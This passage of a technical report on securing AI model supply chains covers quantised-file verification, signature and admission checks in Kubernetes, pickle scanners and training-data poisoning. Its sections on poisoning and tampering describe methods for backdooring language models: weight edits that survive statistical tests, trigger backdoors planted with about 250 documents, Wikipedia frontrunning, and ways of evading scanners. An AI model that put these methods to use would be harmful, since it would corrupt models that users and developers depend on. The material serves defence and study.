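A verifier who can't reproduce the conversion environment might accept a file that nearly matches their own build. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering this would let through. Honest builds on different machines changed about 0.2% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Raising or lowering a 4-bit number by one typically moves a weight about 20 times as far as an honest difference does, so random tampering becomes detectable once there is enough of it. But a verifier who doesn't know which environment the converter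 used has to allow for larger honest differences. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about two million randomly placed changes could then go unnoticed.

An attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs to change far fewer of them. The researchers slightly changed the weights that represent a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". All three of their statistical tests missed the changes. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They conclude that verifiers should require an exact match.

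Checking only a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. Suppose a file has *N* units, an attacker has altered *m* of them, and the verifier rebuilds *k* units chosen at random after the converter has committed to the file. The chance of finding at least one altered unit is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ, approximately, as long as *k* is much smaller than *N*

If an attacker alters 0.1% of the units, a verifier who checks 3,000 units at random has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one altered unit. A quantised model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million units of 256 weights each, so 0.1% is about 27,000 units. If the attacker alters only 100 units, the verifier needs about 800,000 checks for the same chance. If the attacker alters only one, the verifier has to check 95% of the file.

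The verifier also has to know that each unit's source weights are genuine. If the developer published only one digest for each weight file, the verifier has to download the whole file to check it, which removes much of the benefit of sampling.

### What an exact match leaves open

Someone who rebuilds a file uses inputs supplied by the converter, which may already be corrupt. In Liu and Tsai's trial, *W* was the full-precision GGUF file that the volunteer had uploaded, not the developer's original weights. A dishonest converter could put a backdoor into that file and then quantise it honestly. To rule this out, a verifier must also repeat the conversion to full-precision GGUF, starting from the files the developer signed. Liu and Tsai did this for one model and got an exact match. A malicious importance matrix would also pass the rebuild check, because a rebuild shows which matrix the converter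 used but not whether it was harmless.

The developer's own weights can be the source of harmful behaviour in a quantised model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker can prepare a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantisation. An honest rebuild of the quantised model from those weights will reproduce the behaviour.

The trial also compared only the weights. The quantising tool records in the metadata where the importance matrix was stored on the converter's disk, and this harmless difference would have changed the digests of the complete files. Liu and Tsai copied the tokenizer and chat template from the published file, so the trial would not have detected a doctored template like those in the Mir2k files. A verifier has to compare the template with the developer's original separately.

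*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* found that signing only the weights leaves templates and other metadata unprotected. The remedy is to sign the whole release and verify all of it before use.

A quantised file may fail to work even if it exactly matches a rebuild from the original weights. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven of them, all heavily quantised versions of small models, solved at most six of 164 tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the developers' original weights, and every tensor matched, so nobody had tampered with these files. The conversions had used no importance matrix. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, adding one raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks in three of the four failing formats.

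In an earlier version of the same study, Patodiya had called these files defective conversions after comparing them with another converter's files, which, unlike these, were made with an importance matrix. Ollama's library pages didn't state the recipe, so Patodiya mistook a difference in method for a fault in the files.

### What a converter would have to sign

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest of their inputs. For the quantised helpdesk-7b, it could contain the following:

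| Entry | Content | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Digests of the company's weight files and of the full-precision GGUF file | Links the result to the files the company signed |
| Recipe | The format of every tensor | "Q4_K_M" alone doesn't determine it |
| Calibration | The digest of the importance matrix and where to get it | A recomputed matrix gives different weights |
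| Environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type, contraction setting | Standard builds on different machines can disagree |
| Other components | Digests of the tokenizer and chat template | A rebuild would otherwise copy an altered template |
| Result | `5f2e…` | Ties the manifest to one file |

A converter could record this as SLSA provenance, which can hold all of it. But SLSA doesn't require these entries, and neither do CycloneDX or the IETF draft on model attestation. The ggufpacker tool already records the inputs of the conversions it packages and publishes signed confirmations that other machines got the same result.

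Most users would not repeat a conversion themselves, so in the proposal independent rebuilders do it and publish signed results in a transparency log, where nobody can remove a report of a mismatch without detection. When all honest rebuilds agree, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file.

The rebuilders have to be independent. Patodiya found that one of the faulty files in Ollama's library was also on Hugging Face under three unrelated names. Two were exact copies, and the third had the same weights but different metadata. Someone who took all four files for separate conversions would have counted one conversion four times.

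### Software builds and hardware attestation

Software developers have worked on the same problem for years. More than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux distribution, are identical when the project rebuilds them under different conditions. Many of the remaining differences in ordinary software come from details such as timestamps and folder names, which developers can standardise without affecting the program. In a quantised model, the differences are in the weights, so nobody can remove them afterwards. Liu and Tsai see two options, recording the environment or choosing settings that make it irrelevant, and Debian also uses both.

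Hardware attestation works even if repeating the quantisation doesn't give identical results. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer sends the encrypted model to a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE quantises it, returns the result and publishes an attestation that links the digests of the original and quantised models.

Attestation is a better choice than rebuilding for closed models because the developer doesn't have to reveal the weights to anyone, whereas a rebuilder needs a full copy. Attestation could also cover conversion methods that run on graphics processors and may not produce the same bytes every time.

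In return, users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer (Amazon in the prototype) and the program inside the TEE, as with attested training. Schnabl and colleagues report that their system costs 21.7 times as much as an ordinary graphics processor when running a model on test questions. Cost matters less for conversion, which happens only once per file.

Attestation also has to happen during the conversion. A GGUF file that a volunteer made last year can't be given a hardware attestation now, but an outsider can still try to rebuild it. Patodiya did this for nine files in Ollama's library, the five faulty ones and four that worked, without any record from their converters. None of the nine was made with an importance matrix, the input that is hardest to reproduce.

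## Checking a model before it runs

A signature on helpdesk-7b protects a server only if some program checks the model's files against it and refuses to run them when they don't match. Publishers usually leave this check to users, who have to do it by hand. A company can automate it at several points between the hub and the running model.

| Where the check sits | What it can see | What can still change afterwards |
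|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The uploaded files and their signature | The hub's copy, the files in transit, the server's copy |
| Admission, when a group of servers accepts a new deployment | The deployment's settings and any signatures in the registry | Files that a program fetches later |
| Download | Every byte as it arrives | The server's copy |
| Just before loading | The files on disk | The files between the check and the load |

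A check at the hub helps every downloader at once. In Sigstore's design, the hub can verify a model's signature and the proof that the signature is in the transparency log. But users then have to trust the hub, and they may want stricter rules than it applies. CoSAI wants users to set the rules, partly because this lets them react more easily to an attack. If someone stole the login a company uses to sign its models, a customer could stop accepting that identity the same day, without waiting for the hub.

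### What an admission check can vouch for

Many companies run models on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across a group of servers. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, small groups that can share storage. Before creating a pod, Kubernetes can send the request for it to an admission controller, a program that approves, changes or rejects requests. At that point the model's files may not have arrived, so the controller can check only the reference to them.

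*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study, examines when that is enough. It compares four ways of delivering a model in KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes. Its author, Georgii Kliukovkin, wrote the code for two of them.

| Delivery path | What downloads the model | Server keeps a copy for the next start | Admission check can vouch for the files | Status in the study |
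|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper container (`oci://`) | The server's container software | Yes | Yes | In use |
| Image volume (`oci+native://`) | Kubernetes' own program on the server | Yes | Yes | Merged into KServe |
| Registry download by KServe (`oci+fetch://`) | KServe's storage initializer | No | No | Under review |
| Cloud storage or hub (`s3://`, `gs://`, `hf://`) | KServe's storage initializer | No | No | In use, and the most common |

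With a helper container or an image volume, the model is an OCI package and the pod's settings refer to it directly. If the settings contain the digest `a91c…`, the controller can check the company's signature on that digest, and the server can download only the package that matches it.

The storage initializer runs inside the new pod and fetches the model before the model server starts. The pod's settings contain only the address it will open. If helpdesk-7b were in a cloud storage folder, an attacker with access to that folder could replace the files after the controller approved the pod but before the download started, even if the controller had inspected the files at that address. The same is true of `oci+fetch://`, even though its files come from an OCI registry.

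Kliukovkin concludes that a company should check a model at admission where it can, and otherwise in the program that downloads the files. He has proposed adding such a check to the storage initializer, but KServe's developers were still reviewing the design at the time of the study. Image volumes also need further work, because current admission controllers find image volume references only with custom configuration.

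### The cost of delivery and hashing

The study measured how long a new pod takes to return its first prediction. It used files the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter. For repeat starts from a saved copy, results were similar with a 2 GB file, the size of a model with 1 billion parameters.

| Path | Start | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First pull | 443.4 s | 4,585.5 s |
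| Image volume | Copy already on the server | 11.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Helper container | First pull | 363.3 s | 4,603.0 s |
| Helper container | Copy already on the server | 15.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Cloud storage | First download | 137.8 s | 2,318.8 s |
| Cloud storage | Repeat download | 128.4 s | 2,441.6 s |

For the 140 GB model, a repeat start took 11.7 seconds from an image volume and 40.7 minutes from cloud storage, which has to send the whole model again. The first pull of the image volume took about twice as long as a plain download, because the container software writes the package to disk before unpacking it. Image volumes therefore suit a company that repeatedly starts the same model on the same servers. They also allow an admission check.

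These times come from a single rented machine that also hosted the registry and storage. The files held a tiny working model padded with random data, so the times don't include loading a large language model onto graphics processors. The study didn't measure `oci+fetch://`.

A separate test measured the cost of SHA-256 hashing for files from storage:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
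| Hash during the download | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 2,219.8 s (difference under 0.1%) |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s (+7.0%) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because one processor core hashes data faster than it arrives. Hashing afterwards means reading the files again. The machine's 32 GB of memory could still hold much of the 14 GB model, but the machine had to read the 140 GB model from disk a second time. This second read ran at about 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit, so a server with a faster disk would finish it sooner.

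Checking a signature takes extra time too, which the study leaves unmeasured. It doesn't depend on the model's size.

### Digest pinning and signature policy

The simplest rule for a deployment is digest pinning. The company writes the expected digest into the deployment's settings, and the server rejects any model with a different digest. For the packaged helpdesk-7b, the digest is `a91c…`. A folder of loose files has no package digest, so Kliukovkin proposes pinning a digest of the file list instead, such as the digest of the OMS statement.

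Pinning works even if an attacker controls the storage, because the digest is in the deployment's settings rather than beside the model. It relies on those settings being correct, and somebody has to update the digest for every new version. Kliukovkin's proposal doesn't yet work well with Hugging Face addresses whose contents can change.

A signature policy can accept new versions without a new digest. The check would go through these steps:

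1. **Find the signature.** If it is missing, the server refuses the model.
2. **Check the signer.** The signature has to be valid and come from an allowed key or identity. IBM, for example, tells users to require `granite.preview@ibm.com` for its Granite models. With keyless signing, the policy also names the login provider.
3. **Check the model and version.** The signed statement has to name helpdesk-7b and, if possible, the expected version. Otherwise an attacker could substitute any other model that the company has signed.
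4. **Check the files.** The server hashes them, preferably during the download, and compares the results with the signed list.
5. **Refuse on any error.** A verifier that crashes or can't reach a service it needs has not approved the model.

The third step requires publishers to sign useful names. The OMS statement shown earlier for helpdesk-7b gives no version, so the company would have to add one before customers could require a particular version.

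Kliukovkin's design also has a warning mode, which reports a failed check but starts the model anyway. A company could use it briefly to find unsigned models in existing deployments, but he stresses that the mode gives no protection. Teams could have their own settings, but only administrators of the whole cluster could change them, so a careless team couldn't switch off the check.

### Replay, deletion and late changes

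An attacker who controls the storage can replace helpdesk-7b 1.1 with the complete, validly signed 1.0 release, which has a faulty chat template. This is called a replay or rollback attack. If the policy specifies only the signer, the old model passes the check.

Requiring version 1.1 or pinning its digest prevents this. If the policy accepts any version, the server needs another way to detect that 1.0 is out of date, and it can't rely on the storage for that. Kliukovkin lists this as an open question.

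A signature is often an ordinary file beside the model, so deleting it is even easier than replaying one. If the server ran unsigned models, an attacker could alter the model and delete `model.sig`. Refusing unsigned models stops this attack, but it lets anyone who can delete the file prevent the model from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this because the alternative is running a model that may have been altered.

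A model can also change after it has passed verification. In KServe, the verified files would sit in storage that the pod's containers share. A malicious container in the pod, or an administrator with permission to run commands there, could overwrite them. KServe gives the model server read-only access, but this doesn't restrict the other containers. If only the model server crashes and restarts, Kubernetes doesn't run the storage initializer again, so the server loads whatever files are in the shared storage. The design treats the cluster's administrators and the pod's other containers as trusted, and it leaves repeated checks for later.

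### Kyverno and Sigstore's operator

Kyverno is an admission controller that can enforce signature rules for containers. In Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, administrators specify which packages the policy covers and which keys, certificates or identities may sign them. They can also require signed attestations, such as an SBOM in CycloneDX format.

A policy can make Kyverno replace a tag with the digest it currently points to, so that moving the tag after approval doesn't change what is downloaded. `Deny` rejects packages that break the rules, while `Audit` only reports them. Administrators can grant exceptions, so the protection depends partly on who has that permission.

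Identity rules need care because they can contain patterns. Kyverno's documentation shows an exact identity alongside a pattern that matches automated jobs in any GitHub account. If a company copied only the pattern, an attacker could sign a model from their own account and pass the check.

Kyverno doesn't hash model files, so it is useful only for packages whose digest the server will enforce. Sigstore's model validation operator, which Red Hat donated to the project, instead checks files in storage. An operator is a program that adds a function to Kubernetes. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how it works:

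1. The company signs the model with the OMS tool and puts the model and signature in storage that the cluster can reach.
2. An administrator creates a `ModelValidation` record. It gives the location of both and the signer to expect.
3. The administrator adds a label to the pod's settings to request the check.
4. When Kubernetes creates the pod, the operator adds an init container, which has to finish before the main containers start.
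5. The init container runs the OMS tool. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

The operator ignores any pod that doesn't have the label when Kubernetes creates it, so a model goes unchecked if someone forgets the label. When Sigstore described it, the operator also supported only one `ModelValidation` record per namespace (a section of the cluster), which is inconvenient for a team whose models come from different publishers.

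According to Kliukovkin, the operator has no option for pinning a digest and has no information about which address KServe will download from. It has an experimental mode that keeps checking the files while the pod runs. Sigstore calls the operator alpha software, and Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* lists it as an early feature for customers to test.

### Checking the surrounding software

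An unchanged model can still behave differently, or fail to load, after an update to the libraries that run it. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a Python library that checks both the model file and its software environment before loading. When a developer saves a model, the library writes a second file with the model's SHA-256 digest and the versions of Python and certain libraries. The developer can protect this second file with HMAC, the shared-secret code described earlier.

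To load the model, Modelstamp reads the record and checks its HMAC tag if there is one. It then compares the model's size and digest, and then the software versions. It opens the model only after these checks, so a pickle altered after saving can't run its code before them. A wrong digest or tag stops the load, but by default a changed library only produces a warning.

Dhekne tested 14 changes to the environment. Modelstamp reported the relevant library in all ten cases where one had changed, for example when scikit-learn went from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2. It reported nothing in the four cases with no relevant change, including one with updates to six unrelated packages. Eight further tests covered tampering:

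| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the model file | Refused |
| Someone changes the digest in an unprotected record | Refused |
| Someone replaces the model and its protected record with an unprotected pair | Refused |
| Someone replaces them using an untrusted key | Refused |
| Someone replaces a model together with its unprotected record | Accepted |
| Someone edits the model's description in an unprotected record | Accepted |
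| A holder of the shared key replaces the model and record | Accepted |
| Someone puts back an older pair with a valid tag | Accepted |

All 22 results matched Dhekne's predictions. They show that the program follows its design, but they do not measure how often it would catch real attacks. To stop replays, Dhekne suggests adding a trusted record of the current version or a counter that can only go up.

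Verification took 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file, or about 307 MiB per second. At that rate, helpdesk-7b would take about 43 seconds. But Modelstamp's environment check would be of little use for helpdesk-7b, because it tracks only nine packages, which don't include PyTorch or Transformers. It wouldn't detect a server going back to a version of Transformers with the configuration-file flaw.

### Hashing on the graphics processor

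Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), but ordinary tools hash model files on the central processor (CPU). Hashing there takes time, and someone could change the model afterward, on its way to the GPU. Some systems also move files from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models after they arrive in GPU memory. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many of them at once, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. It then compares the final digest with a signed statement in Sigstore's format.

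The researchers tried three ways of reading the weights. Copying them into one continuous block needed as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8,623 MB for the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. Hashing each layer separately can show which one has changed, but it was usually the slowest method. Hashing the weights in place was usually the fastest and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

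On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the in-place method was 11 to 269 times as fast as a CPU, with the highest figure for SHA-3. With SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, it was at most 30 times as fast on the same card and 52 times as fast on an A100.

The largest model in these tests, GPT2-XL, is far smaller than current language models. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. In the experiments, the data still passed through CPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi didn't measure the full benefit of direct loading.

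Checking this late also has disadvantages. If the weights come from a pickle, any malicious code in it has already run by the time Sentry hashes them. Sentry's model digest covers the weights but not the chat template or tokenizer, which must be checked separately. Because Sentry doesn't hash whole files, its digest won't match the file digests in an ordinary OMS signature, so the publisher would have to sign the model with Sentry as well.

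In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), Spoczynski and Melara, who also worked on Atlas, propose a similar system for GPUs from different makers. If a model doesn't fit into GPU memory, their design hashes it one part at a time and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. They also want hardware to attest the check, but this has to wait for Intel's TDX Connect, which would extend a trusted execution environment to the GPU.

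They write that checking a 100 GB model would take seconds instead of minutes, but they give no measured times. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte. But they put the connection to the GPU at 32 GB per second, so just moving a gigabyte to the GPU takes about 31 milliseconds.

The design is supposed to leave no gap between checking a model and using it, but the paper's sample code for PyTorch has one. The code reads and hashes the model file, then has PyTorch open it again, so an attacker who replaced the file in between would get an unchecked model loaded. The sample also marks the model as verified without comparing its hash to an expected value, unless the user supplies keys for a signature check. Spoczynski and Melara's design is therefore plausible, but the evidence for Sentry is stronger.

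### Safe formats and malware scanners

A valid signature doesn't stop a signed pickle from running harmful code. Safe file formats and scanners guard against this whether or not the signer is honest. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that safetensors files contain no executable logic. Opening one therefore can't run an attacker's code unless the loading software has a flaw.

Developers have been slow to give up the older formats. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models use Safetensors. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month and found pickles in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two shares don't add up to 100% because they come from different sets of models, and many recent,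 popular releases already use Safetensors.

A company that has to use pickles can open them with a restricted loader, which permits only listed operations. In the tests for *PickleBall* (2025), both the PickleBall loader and PyTorch's own restricted mode blocked every malicious model. A scanner called ModelScan missed nine of them, including five that used functions not on its list of dangerous ones. But restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252, about 20%.

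Scanners inspect a file without running it. Qin and colleagues tested three on 706 popular pickle models in which they had found nothing malicious by hand:

| Scanner | Share of the harmless models it could scan that it flagged |
|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 99.6% |

ModelScan could scan only about 70% of the files, which makes its low rate less impressive. The 706 models included all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Most of these were image-recognition models that used a Python function attackers also use.

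All the scanners also failed to read seven files whose pickles were packed in ways that the loading software can handle but the scanners can't. Qin and colleagues built two more attacks around a table in which Python looks up functions by number. The pickle first changes the table so that a number leads to a function that runs system commands. ModelScan passed both files, Fickling failed to read them, and PickleScan flagged both.

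Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, uses the normal loading software to find the pickle, then simulates its instructions without running the dangerous ones. It uses a language model to assess whether the suspicious steps only rebuild a model or do something else. In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to the two that mattered.

On 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO missed no attack and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its developers assembled this test set, which includes attacks they had discovered, so DITTO may do worse on new attacks. An attacker could also try to mislead the language model with text inside the pickle. Even a 0.7% error rate would mean about 67 false alarms among the 9,544 pickle files in the Hugging Face survey.

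A missing scan result needs the same caution as a missing signature. Hugging Face had no valid result for 685 of those files. A company that runs every file that has no warning attached would also run these, although nobody has said they are safe.

Pickle scanners look for dangerous code, not harmful answers, so they can't detect weights that someone has altered to make a model misbehave.

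## What packaging and provenance do against data poisoning

Attackers can compromise a model without touching its files by corrupting the data it learns from. Packaging helps detect this if someone changes a dataset after its collector has approved it, because the dataset no longer matches its digest. If the data was already harmful at approval, the digest, the signature and all later records will match it, so checking them won't reveal the problem.

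### Datasets that change after approval

Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images, which would take up several hundred terabytes. A picture can change between the day the maintainer lists it and the day somebody downloads it.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe split-view poisoning, in which a dataset's maintainer and a later user see different content at the same web address. An attacker can change the content by buying website names that expired when their owners stopped paying for them. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

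They bought expired domain names that appeared in ten datasets and counted the requests, without serving any pictures. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained image models on it. One attack made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and another made a content filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time. They also checked two of the datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

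Their defence uses one digest per picture:

1. When the maintainer first downloads picture *x*, they compute *h* = *H*(*x*) and publish it beside the address and caption.
2. Later, a user's download tool fetches whatever is now at that address, *x*′.
3. The tool computes *H*(*x*′) and compares it with *h*.
4. If the two differ, the tool discards the picture.

Six datasets have since gained SHA-256 digests, and img2dataset, the most widely used download tool, now has an option to check them. Two older face datasets already had digests, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

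The maintainer also has to compute the digests early enough. When COYO-700M came out, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year. If a maintainer hashed the images only at release, some digests could be of an attacker's images.

The defence discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the digest just as an attack would. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, but attackers can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

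### Signed snapshots

A developer who can store the data avoids this loss by freezing a copy. For the support conversations behind helpdesk-7b, the procedure could be:

1. The company reviews the conversations and makes a copy that nobody edits any more.
2. It hashes the copy, which gives `6ef5…`.
3. It signs a statement with the digest, the source and the date, and records the signature in a transparency log.
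4. Before training, the training system checks the signature and the signer, hashes the data and compares the result with `6ef5…`.
5. If they differ, training doesn't start, and someone compares the data with the frozen copy to find out what changed.
6. The training platform records `6ef5…` as an input in its provenance statement.

An attacker who edits the stored conversations between steps 3 and 4 causes a mismatch. For public datasets, Carlini and colleagues suggest a transparency log for the whole list of addresses, captions and digests, so that a compromised maintainer can't secretly give one user a different list.

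Data can also change between the check and the training, so Sentry hashes training data as it loads, as well as models. Like PAL\*M, it uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Gan and Ghodsi also designed it for batches that mix data from several providers. For each provider, Sentry computes a sum:

*L* = *h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ) mod *q*

where *h* turns each example into a large number and *q* is a fixed limit. After the last batch, Sentry compares *L* with the total that the provider signed. When a provider adds or removes an example, it can update its total by adding or subtracting one term. On a GPU, hashing datasets this way was up to 180 times as fast as on a CPU.

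This check has two gaps. First, the total is complete only after the last batch, so by the time a mismatch appears, the model has trained on the altered data and the developer has to discard that run. Second, as the paper describes it, an image's digest covers its pixels but not its label, so an attacker who changed only the labels would not change the total.

### Data that is already harmful at approval

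Suppose an attacker poses as a customer and plants conversations in the company's support system months before anyone collects them. The reviewers don't notice, and the planted text becomes part of `6ef5…`. The table compares this with planting the same text after approval.

| Check | Planted after approval | Planted before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the dataset before training | The digest isn't `6ef5…` | The digest is `6ef5…` |
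| Signature on the snapshot | Doesn't match the data | Valid |
| The platform's provenance statement | Records a digest nobody approved | Correctly records `6ef5…` |
| AI SBOM, if it lists the approved dataset | Contradicts the provenance | Agrees with the provenance |
| Signature on the finished model | Valid | Valid |

Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that their own training platform, AIBoMGen, also fails to detect such "malicious but valid datasets". They suggest adding tools to detect poisoned data, but the platform's digests and signatures would not help those tools identify it.

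An attacker who knows when a snapshot will be taken can make sure it includes the harmful version. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot of all its articles twice a month, and many developers train on them. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying software goes through the articles in a fixed order, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the change permanently even if an editor reverted it an hour later. Any digest of the snapshot would also be computed from the vandalised text.

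The researchers call this frontrunning and estimate from past edits that it could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits themselves. Their estimate leaves out Wikipedia's blocks and limits on fast editing, which would probably lower the real figure.

For Wikipedia snapshots, timing is a better defence than hashing. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90% of them would be safe from a single edit that moderators revert after 2.5 hours, their average time to detect vandalism. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits they catch from 50% to 90%.

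Moderators can catch only what they recognise as harmful, and automatic screening has the same limit. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### About 250 documents

Researchers used to measure the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of training data poisoned. By that measure, large models seemed safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

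They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The backdoor counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

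The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

Reviewers are unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents by reading samples. If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned and a team reads 100,000 at random, the chance that it sees even one is 1 − (1 − 250/10⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.5%. The team would also have to recognise that document as poisoned. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work showing that a backdoor's trigger need not appear explicitly in the training data, so searching for suspicious phrases may not help.

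Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that the company behind helpdesk-7b controls. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The backdoors in the models trained from scratch only made them write gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned documents. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers give a model before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

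### Getting poison into a training set

An attacker who publishes 250 documents can't assume that any of them will reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages, so that no real site was affected, and ran the pages through the filters behind an open training set. The chance that a comment gets through is the product of three probabilities:

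| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore need to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software. The estimate assumes that every page with a recognised comment system is open to the attacker and that no moderators delete spam, so the real number could be higher.

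The comments also had less effect on finished models than on raw ones. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and all the models picked up the preference. After instruction tuning, which turns a raw model into an assistant, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish attacks like those in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

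*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far training has progressed. This is a reason not to treat 250 documents as a constant for every kind of poison. It doesn't directly contradict the 250-document result, because the study involved no trigger and compared how well poisoned and clean models predict ordinary text.

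### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the 250-document study, adding clean data made almost no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made the poison much stronger.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers, so the data contained no German. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael. It still answered everyone else in English.

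Longer training doesn't explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Other experiments gave similar results:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour with the trigger | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
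| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled pictures of digits | Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The researchers suggest that the model can link German to either the task (continuing numbers) or the trigger (the name Michael), because the two always occur together in the poisoned lists. Linking German to the task would take a smaller change, and nobody would notice because ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers. The clean lists have the same task but no German, so with them the model could link German only to the name.

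They express this in a simple formula for the share *L* of the behaviour that the model learns to show after the trigger:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how difficult it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. Adding unrelated clean data (*q* = 0) has no effect.

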